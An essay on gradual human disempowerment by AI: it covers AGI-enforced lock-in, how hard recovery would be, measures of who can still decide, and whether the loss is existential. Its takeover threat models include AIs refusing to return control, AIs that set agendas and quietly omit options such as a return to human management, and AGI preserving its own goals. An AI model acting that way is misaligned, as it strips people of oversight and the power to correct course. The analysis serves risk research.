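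In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government might use AGI to keep its constitution in force indefinitely. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It then lets this AGI govern, or builds all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case of disaster. Because an AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals, the government can also reload the original to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of asking the Supreme Court, to interpret the American constitution.

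Preserved copies of early AGIs might be less helpful than this suggests. An AGI from the regime's first year would know nothing about the following thousand, so someone would have to explain each new dispute to it and could influence its answer by how they did so. The plan also requires developers to be able to give an AGI the goals they intend. If they fail, their chosen values won't last, though an AGI with other goals might preserve its own by the same methods.

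MacAskill describes several other ways values could persist. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies. A dictator who could design his citizens' preferences would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. Believers might alter their brains so that no evidence could shake their faith. The events that used to upset such plans might also become rarer, because rulers with very capable AI would make fewer mistakes and there might eventually be no major inventions left to make.

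Hardly anything in history has lasted for long, but MacAskill does not think this is a good guide to the future. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but not when. MacAskill guesses that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Holden Karnofsky, who also relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, was less comfortable with the idea. He admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

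A regime might not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can keep power for ten years and use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure a further 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten stages, which total 10,230 years. A regime with a constant 1 per cent yearly chance of falling also has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years, but practically no chance of surviving ten thousand. Even the regime MacAskill imagines will eventually fall, though, unless its leaders also make each stage safer than the last.

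The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already passed it. That would be true if the United States won the race to superintelligent AI and the institutions that followed enforced the founders' liberal values.

### Whether a drift could last as long

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence through gradual disempowerment effectively irreversible. Because nobody in that scenario writes a constitution or orders AI to defend it, they need another reason to expect the loss to last.

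MacAskill's account of how a regime could last doesn't simply carry over to gradual disempowerment, because competition drives gradual disempowerment. He lists competition between people, companies and countries among the things that have kept history changing, and expects a lasting regime to need either no serious rivals or rivals who cannot conquer it. As long as companies and governments compete hard enough to push people out of decisions, they can presumably also push each other out, so no particular regime is safe.

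But people could remain without influence even if no regime survived for long. After cars and lorries replaced horses, hundreds of car companies went bankrupt, but horses did not come back into use. Nobody had to ban them, because each new company had the same reasons as the last for not using them. Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in covers this kind of case. They count a feature of the world as locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has gone, even if everything else keeps changing.

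People would try much harder to regain influence than horses did to regain their role after engines replaced them, and a gradual loss would leave people with some advantages. There would be no robot army under orders to stop them. A solar storm that damaged data centres could make human work valuable again, and perhaps nobody would have prepared for it. Workers and voters may also resist while they still have leverage, as *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts. If people had even a 1 per cent chance of regaining influence each year, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

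The argument about AGI institutions therefore gives little direct support to the claim that a drift would be permanent. It shows that technology could make a society last, but the claim about drift needs separate evidence that the chance of recovery would keep falling.

However, a drift might only have to last until somebody set up a permanent order. Suppose people lose most of their influence by 2060, and in 2090 an AI-run alliance defeats its rivals and writes a constitution that AGI will enforce. Unless people had regained their influence in those 30 years, they would have little say in the constitution. Settling space could have a similar effect. MacAskill thinks star systems may be far easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever had power when settlement began could keep what they claimed indefinitely.

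### Lost skills, dependence and rivalry

In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control. The AIs in charge might not return it, people might have lost the skills to manage without them, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated. The last two could also make recovery harder for decades before AI is in control.

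People could lose skills even if AI always gave them good advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works out why a drug isn't helping her patient may discover something that other doctors can use. If an AI tells her what to prescribe, she has less reason to work it out, and the other doctors learn nothing from her. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can make people in the model better off, but very accurate AI agents make them worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. The model also has a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge, similar to the threshold in the equation above.

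This is a theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and nobody knows where such a tipping point would be in a real profession. The result also assumes that general knowledge survives only if people keep learning. If AI did medical research and published it, the stock of knowledge could grow while doctors understood less and less of it. Patients might do very well, but doctors would be unable to tell when to overrule the AI.

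Losing a skill usually makes recovery slow rather than impossible. In the 2000s the United States found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left or retired. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. But the government still had chemists who could work on the problem. A country that had stopped training chemists would first have to teach new ones from textbooks, and recovery would take a generation rather than a few years.

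If people needed AI for food, water and electricity, they could not credibly threaten to switch it off. Suppose running a country's power grid by hand takes 5,000 engineers and only 200 are left. Switching off the AI that runs the grid could then kill many people. But people could regain their influence without running the grid themselves if they replaced that AI with one that followed their instructions. Depending on AI that people can replace would therefore be much safer than depending on a few systems whose suppliers all refuse the same orders.

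Competition could discourage even a country with the skills to reverse the loss from trying. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* points out that competition can trap everyone in an arrangement that serves them badly. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* uses the term "competitive erosion" for the case where no coalition is strong enough to stop this.

Suppose a country returns most decisions to people, and its economy then grows by 3 per cent a year while its rival's grows by 8 per cent. If the two economies started out equal, after 20 years the country's would be 39 per cent of the size of its rival's. Its government may well hand the decisions back to AI, but it would be forced to do so only if the rival could use its extra wealth to threaten it. If defending territory were much easier than conquering it, as MacAskill thinks it might become, a slower-growing country could keep its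 people in charge and accept being poorer.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to recover through a "capacity cascade", in which they keep moving money and staff from long-term planning to the latest crisis. For example, an economist who could forecast slower dangers is interrupted so often that she leaves. Rebuilding her department would take years of steady funding, while an AI system offers results immediately. Once expertise falls below a certain level, no government finds rebuilding worth the trouble.

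In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach this level within 15 to 20 years if they do nothing. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay it to between 25 and 35 years. These dates come from equations in a short workshop paper, not from observing any government, so they are weak evidence about timing. Sahoo also grants that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise. His simulated governments fail to do so because rebuilding is expensive and other things seem more urgent, but a frightened government might pay for it anyway. On this account, the loss would be permanent only if no government ever became frightened enough to pay.

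### Measuring who can still decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how far such a process has gone. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a question if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them.

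In a planning committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can pass a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take two seats, only one of these coalitions consists entirely of people, though the AIs still need at least one person to agree with them. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide everything by themselves, and the two remaining people can decide nothing without an AI. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size alone would not show the change.

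This committee lost control because AI gained votes, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which people lose their places in the decision, and agenda control, in which people keep all the votes but AI decides which options they vote on.

An old puzzle in social choice theory shows how much power can come from setting the order of votes. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a park, a road and a school. The first prefers the park, then the road, then the school. The second prefers the road, then the school, then the park. The third prefers the school, then the park, then the road. In a vote between two options, the park beats the road, the road beats the school, and the school beats the park, each by two votes to one. Now suppose the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with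 the park and the road, the school wins. If it starts with the road and the school, the park wins, and if it starts with the school and the park, the road wins. An AI that sets the order can therefore choose the result without having a vote.

An AI can do even more by leaving options out. Boudreaux told RAND that this would be practically invisible, because people would never hear about the missing options. It could especially hinder recovery. An AI that ranks proposals by cost might never list a return to human management, which would almost always be expensive, so the council would never vote on it. The councillors could fix this fairly easily by adding proposals themselves, but only while they still know enough to think of them.

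Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The researchers treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest that governments monitor how close they are to it. But the coalition could consist of a few people instead of AI systems, so reaching the end state could mean that power had become concentrated among humans. The end state would also not be permanent just because nobody else could win a vote. Absolute monarchs came close to deciding everything alone, and several lost their thrones to people who had no formal say. The model describes who can decide under the existing rules, but whether outsiders could break those rules depends on things like skills, weapons and how hard it would be to do without AI.

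### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest monitoring human influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's ability to steer institutions. Some of these measures would slow the loss or make it less likely, while others would help people undo it.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the make-up of decisive coalitions over many years, because no single change is likely to look alarming. Boudreaux is also developing "agency audits", which would examine how a new AI model might affect human decisions, just as companies already test whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Governments could make such warnings more useful by deciding in advance how to respond. For instance, a law could suspend a ministry's use of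 AI if its staff failed a test of whether they could explain its decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues would also require human oversight of critical decisions, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the armed forces and essential infrastructure. A rule that reserved three of the planning committee's five seats for people would stop the AIs from deciding alone, but the AIs could still set the agenda and the people could still lose their competence. Kulveit and colleagues partly address this by proposing that people should be able to understand what AI systems produce, though companies would have a reason to weaken that standard if complicated plans worked better.

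Moon and Boudreaux's most direct proposal is that organisations should test whether they could restore human decision-making. The hammer company could spend a week each year letting its staff set the prices and choose the suppliers. It would lose some money, but it would find out which decisions nobody could make any more, and could train people before the last experts retired. Even a very competitive institution may maintain a skill it rarely uses if it can imagine needing it. The US Naval Academy, for example, stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with GPS.

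But the navy wanted a backup in case its equipment failed, and companies might not pay for staff whose main purpose was to let people change their minds about AI. Sahoo therefore thinks constitutions should protect some inefficiency. Governments would give long-term institutions budgets that could not be cut in a crisis, and people would deliberate on the most important decisions even if AI could decide better, because they lose the ability when they don't use it. He would also limit corporate political speech and flows of money between sectors, so that failures in one part of society did not spread to others. These measures would preserve the means of recovery, but his own argument implies that governments are unlikely to adopt them late, because if institutions drop human deliberation for being slow, they will probably not agree to make it compulsory.

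Developers could also try to build AI that keeps people's options open. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates a person choosing between several actions while an AI gives small nudges towards the one it considers best. The AI also affects how valuable each action is, and over time this can leave the person with fewer options worth choosing. The paper proposes an AI that estimates people's future agency and penalises choices that would reduce it. In the simulation, such an AI preserved the person's options, but only with a fixed limit on how far their value could fall, so the result was nearly assumed from the start. Deciding which options matter would be much harder with real people. For example, an AI that recommends the best route home makes other routes less familiar, but hardly anyone would want it to stop.

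None of these measures removes the pressure from foreign rivals. MacAskill thinks two countries could in principle sign a treaty for AGI to enforce, provided each could verify the goals of the other's military and police AI. Such verification would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work internally. He has in mind treaties that prevent war or economic conflict, but countries could also use one to keep certain decisions in human hands without either falling behind the other.

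Such a treaty would have to last without preventing people from correcting its mistakes. If nobody could amend it, people would lose some of the influence it was supposed to protect. If a majority could amend any part of it, an AI that persuaded the majority could remove that protection. Germany's constitution handles a similar problem by allowing most amendments but forbidding any that would abolish democracy. Judges and officials have to enforce that rule, but people would have to trust AI to enforce a similar rule in the treaty.

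## Whether the loss counts as an existential risk

A permanent loss of human influence over markets and states would be an existential catastrophe only if it also destroyed most of the good that the future could have held, so it depends on what kind of world follows. People might be unable to secure food or freedom, which is absolute disempowerment, or they might live well but decide very little. A small group might rule everyone else, or people might willingly hand control to AI.

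### Where the four outcomes fit

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by whether civilisation reaches technological maturity, which means coming close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it, or because a stable world regime blocks new technology. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity but can only ever achieve a small part of the value that was possible. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

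Most versions of disempowerment would be what Bostrom calls flawed realisations, since an economy run by AI would presumably keep developing new technology. His examples include a civilisation that never puts its technology to good use and one that does so at first but is bound to degenerate. He suggests that economic competition between machine intelligences could cause this decline. Critch and Russell's production web follows a similar course, pleasing most people before it uses up their farmland and water.

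According to an Effective Altruism Forum article, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The article's example comes from Scott Alexander, who imagined a society where everyone has to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates this, but anyone who stops alone will be killed. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most people want, such as a world that has handed everything to digital minds that turn out to have no experiences.

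Applied to the four outcomes, these categories give roughly the following results:

| Outcome | Bostrom's class | Ord's kind of dystopia | What would make it existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot secure basic needs or freedoms | Flawed realisation, or extinction if all intelligent life dies out | Undesired, if competition produces it | Little of value comes from what the AIs do |
| People live well but decide little | Flawed realisation, if any | Undesired or desired, depending on whether people come to like it | Most resources go to waste |
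| A small group rules everyone else | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if the group blocks technology | Enforced | The group and its successors use their power badly |
| People willingly hand control to AI | Flawed realisation, if any | Desired | The AIs neither live well nor create much else of value |

Absolute disempowerment is the easiest of these to classify. Bostrom expects general agreement that it would be an existential catastrophe if a small population lived miserably forever in a wrecked ecosystem while great technology went unused. But under absolute disempowerment AIs would be using the technology, so someone who thought the AIs' lives were going very well could still disagree that it was an existential catastrophe.

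Permanent rule by a small group would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Rulers who could never be removed might fill the galaxy with happy people who had no vote, which would still be a permanent injustice. A future with popular support could also be an existential catastrophe, since a majority can choose a terrible future by mistake.

The hardest case to classify is one in which people live well but decide little, and Bostrom's article gives some support both for and against calling it an existential risk. When he ranks risks by how many people they affect and how badly, he requires an existential risk to be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Comfortable disempowerment need not make anyone's life worse. But he defines existential risk in terms of lost potential, and he counts a future full of minds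 that are far less happy than they could have been as a flawed realisation. He seems to compare the future with what was possible rather than with how people live today.

### From lost influence to lost potential

Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord in calling even comfortable disempowerment a loss of human potential. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as enormous computing facilities running calculations people cannot understand, for goals irrelevant to humans.

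People can lose control of resources without losing the good those resources could do. If a woman inherits a fortune but a trustee she can't dismiss takes charge of it, she loses control immediately. Whether the world is worse off depends on what the trustee does with the money and what she would have done with it. Similarly, humanity's loss of influence means a loss of potential only if people would have used their influence well and whatever replaces them does not.

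Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue for the second of these conditions, since they think institutions serve people because the institutions need them. They say little about the first. They measure institutions by how well they satisfy what people want, and say they are not arguing about whether institutions are ethical or just. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with value, so the argument also needs the premise that people, given enough time, would want and create something valuable. That premise is plausible, but factory farming shows that it isn't obvious.

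Bostrom gives a better reason to connect influence with potential. He points out that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so we should preserve, and preferably improve, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. If humanity could no longer change anything, it could not act on what it learned. For example, if people discovered in 2300 that the AI economy was causing immense suffering in some kind of mind that nobody had thought about, they would be unable to stop it.

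This argument supports keeping someone in charge who can learn and change course, which favours people only if they would do this better than AI. Bostrom also says that permanently preventing humanity from transforming its own biology could be an existential catastrophe. A constitution that kept power forever in the hands of people exactly like us might therefore also destroy humanity's potential.

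Another defense of the step does not depend on how much value people would produce. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope of a more just society. Adams thinks the shape of human history matters beyond how well people live at any particular time. On this view, people living in a world that others direct may have lost something important even if they are all comfortable and happy. But they could still raise children, make music and study mathematics, so much of the project could continue.

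Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by listing permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint in its own right, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, even if people remain prosperous. The term can be defined this way, but they then need a separate argument that disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction, because calling it existential no longer implies that.

### Whether people could die out

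Kulveit and colleagues also claim that gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. They reason that the loss would be global and permanent, and that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish, but AI companies could outbid them for those resources.

People do need a lot of the Earth, since farms occupy nearly half of its habitable land. Economic growth could make that land more expensive to leave to people, so the argument that a very rich economy could easily afford to feed everyone is less convincing for land than for most other things. Suppose a field produces $1,000 worth of food a year and would earn $2,000 as a site for solar panels. Leaving it to the farmer costs the economy $1,000 a year. If the AI economy grows until the site would earn $1 million, doing so costs almost $1 million a year. However, cheap energy and better technology might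 let people grow food on far less land, and AI companies might find more sunlight and raw materials in space.

High prices alone would not cause extinction, because a farmer who owns her field can refuse to sell it and a government can reserve land for food. People would have to lose these protections in every country. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people are spread across the world in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction also needs a reason why nobody could intervene or adapt. A famine that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 80 million people. Competition for resources is a much better explanation of why people might become desperately poor than of why the last of them would die. For everyone to die, something would have to make nearly the whole planet uninhabitable, as the production web does when it uses up the oxygen.

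Extinction could also follow long after people had lost control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everyone dies. They would say that the existential catastrophe happened when the regime took over, because from then on something was bound to kill everyone eventually. People without influence might similarly be unable to prepare for an eruption, and the AIs in charge might have no reason to protect them from one.

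Bostrom defines extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so the death of every human being would not necessarily count. If AIs survived, he would have to ask whether their future was a flawed realisation. Greaves prefers a definition that requires the survivors to be sentient as well as intelligent. But she says that a takeover by AIs without feelings need not be an existential catastrophe if they went on to create many other beings with good lives. Readers who find this unacceptable probably think that humanity matters in a way that these impartial definitions leave out.

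### Measuring the loss by expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also imagine a world dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability, where value means whatever is worth caring about.

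Suppose that people could have directed all the resources civilisation will ever reach, but instead live well on 1 per cent of them, and the other 99 per cent goes to nothing of value. How much have they lost? If value rises in proportion to resources, they have lost 99 per cent. If value levels off early, they may have lost very little. A simple way to represent levelling off is

V = r / (r + k)

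where r is the share of resources that people use well and k is the share at which value reaches half of its upper limit. The smaller k is, the earlier value levels off.

| How value depends on resources | Value lost when people have 1% |
|---|---|
| In proportion | 99% |
| With the square root | 90% |
| Levels off, k = 1% | About 50% |
| Levels off, k = 0.1% | About 9% |

Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90 per cent or 50 per cent. The same comfortable world could therefore be an existential catastrophe or fall far short of one, depending on how value relates to resources.

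Classical utilitarians think that twice the resources can support twice as many equally happy lives, and so produce twice the value. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years, and that computers throughout the reachable universe could support at least 10^52 lives. By these estimates, if nothing else of value existed, a billion years of good human lives on Earth would achieve one part in 10^36 of the possible value. The EA Forum article says that classical utilitarians might consider a future dystopian even if everyone in it lived forever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries.

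Many people will take this as a reason to reject the proportional view. If what matters is living well, understanding the universe and treating each other justly, one flourishing planet might achieve most of it. Forethought's *Better Futures* assesses separately whether views that set an upper limit on value and views that do not are "fussy". A view with a limit is not necessarily easy to satisfy, because the limit might be very high, or comfort might contribute little towards reaching it.

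The calculation changes if any of its other assumptions do. Suppose that value is proportional to resources and that the best possible use of all of them would be worth 100, so that people living well on 1 per cent achieve 1:

- If AIs get half as much value from each unit of the remaining resources as people would, the total is 50.5, and the loss is about half.
- If people would probably have squandered their influence and achieved only 5, losing it costs 80 per cent of expected value. If they would have achieved only 2, it costs 50 per cent.
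- If people have a 30 per cent chance of regaining control early enough to achieve 100, expected value is still about 31, and they have lost 69 per cent.

If pessimism about people is justified, disempowerment may be less of a catastrophe, because less would be lost. The existing situation may also be worse than most people assume.

A gradual loss is also hard to classify, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a catastrophe as an event. If expected value fell by 5 per cent every year, no single year would be a catastrophe, but half of the original value would be gone after 14 years and 90 per cent after 45. Under one definition that Greaves considers, we compare expected value at two dates, so we could treat the whole period as a single catastrophe even if nobody could say on which day it happened.

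The loss could count as an existential catastrophe even if people didn't know about it. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only the inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else keeps planning to overthrow it. She prefers to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that people who discover the truth later are only learning about it. If people lost influence gradually, there might be no inner circle, and nobody might know that the chance to recover had gone.

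### Whether "potential" is too vague

"Potential" sounds more definite than it is. Greaves considers three things it could mean, and finds only one of them useful.

If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape would not reduce it, because the best future could still happen. If the definition is taken literally, even extinction might not reduce it, since there is a minuscule chance that random physical events would put people back together.

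Humanity's potential could mean how well the future would go if humanity did the best it could. This definition fits disempowerment badly, because people in these scenarios mostly lose their influence by failing to cooperate. If we assumed that everyone followed the best policy, companies and governments would stop competing and keep people in charge, so the calculation would leave out the danger it was meant to measure.

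The remaining option is expected value, weighted by how likely people are to act well or badly. This is precise enough in principle, but the disagreement is then about probabilities nobody knows and values people dispute.

*Democratising Risk* objects to the whole approach. It calls Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" and considers the ones based on expected value more abstract but very similar. It criticises the belief that we have an overwhelming duty to ensure that humanity achieves an enormous future value, through exceptional actions if necessary. This objection seems serious for comfortable disempowerment, where the verdict may depend on whether empty galaxies count as a loss. Most people have never considered that question, and those who have disagree about it. There is also a practical danger that a small group that felt obliged to save humanity's potential by any means would take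 power from everyone else to do it.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out genocide. It argues that genocide fits his own words about constraining humanity's potential, because people who commit it try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. Bostrom could answer that the rest of humanity keeps most of its potential. But someone who values the variety of human cultures more than total well-being might reasonably set a different threshold, and might also be more troubled than a utilitarian by a world in which all human cultures survived only on the margins.

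The concept is still useful despite these disagreements. People with very different values can agree that a permanent, miserable tyranny would count. For less clear cases, Bostrom suggests treating uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts. We could then call something an existential risk even if we knew exactly what would happen, as long as we reasonably thought the outcome might be existentially bad.

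For example, suppose someone gives a one-in-five chance to the proportional view, on which comfortable disempowerment loses 99 per cent of value, and a four-in-five chance to a view on which it loses 9 per cent. The average loss is 27 per cent, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds but far too much to ignore. This average assumes that we can measure both views on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. Bostrom says that exactly how to take moral uncertainty into account is an open question.

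### What follows for priorities

A loss can affect the whole future without being existential. MacAskill distinguishes between making civilisation more likely to survive and improving its trajectory, meaning how well things go for as long as it lasts. Suppose a surviving civilisation would have achieved 60 per cent of what was possible, but disempowerment permanently reduces this to 40 per cent. The future then loses a third of its value, which is not an existential catastrophe by either threshold but is as bad, in expected value, as a one-in-three chance of immediate extinction.

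Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed the rule strictly would not prefer the future worth 60 per cent to the one worth 40 per cent, since both are acceptable. Bostrom doesn't claim that the rule is always right. It works best if most possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. If disempowerment would often lead to a future in between, people who follow the rule could neglect that risk.

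Each outcome needs its own estimates of probability and severity. An outcome in which people lose influence but live comfortably requires fewer things to go wrong than extinction does, so it should be more likely. Even if an argument that most people will lose influence is convincing, multiplying the probability of that loss by the severity of extinction exaggerates the danger.

80,000 Hours lists several reasons why someone might not prioritize gradual disempowerment. It might not be an existential catastrophe, or it might be very unlikely to lead to one. Advanced AI might solve the problem without special effort, or there might be no good solutions. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others. For example, even if the problem is likely and terrible, spending money on it can be a poor use of funds if nobody knows how to reduce it.

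Suppose disempowerment has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would destroy a third of the future's value, while another danger has a 5 per cent chance and would destroy all of it. If a research programme could reduce either probability by a hundredth of its size, work on disempowerment would save 0.067 per cent of the future's value and work on the other danger 0.05 per cent, so work on disempowerment would deserve the money even though the outcome is milder. But if researchers were twice as good at reducing the other danger, that work would deserve the money instead. These numbers are invented, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely disempowerment is. It mostly recommends research to understand the problem better, which makes sense when the answer could change so easily.

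Some ways of preventing disempowerment could increase other risks. A world authority strong enough to stop companies and countries from competing might keep people in charge, but it would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to rule the world.

The absolute size of the loss depends on how long civilisation would otherwise last. The expected number of further centuries it would complete is about four if it has a 20 per cent chance of ending in each century, and about a thousand if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Arguments that existential risks matter more than almost everything else usually assume a future of roughly a thousand centuries or much longer.

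Many harms are worth preventing on either assumption. If people everywhere lost their basic freedoms for 300 years and then recovered them, Bostrom would not have to call this an existential catastrophe, because humanity could still have a very long and good future. But at today's population, roughly 30 billion people would have lived and died in the meantime.
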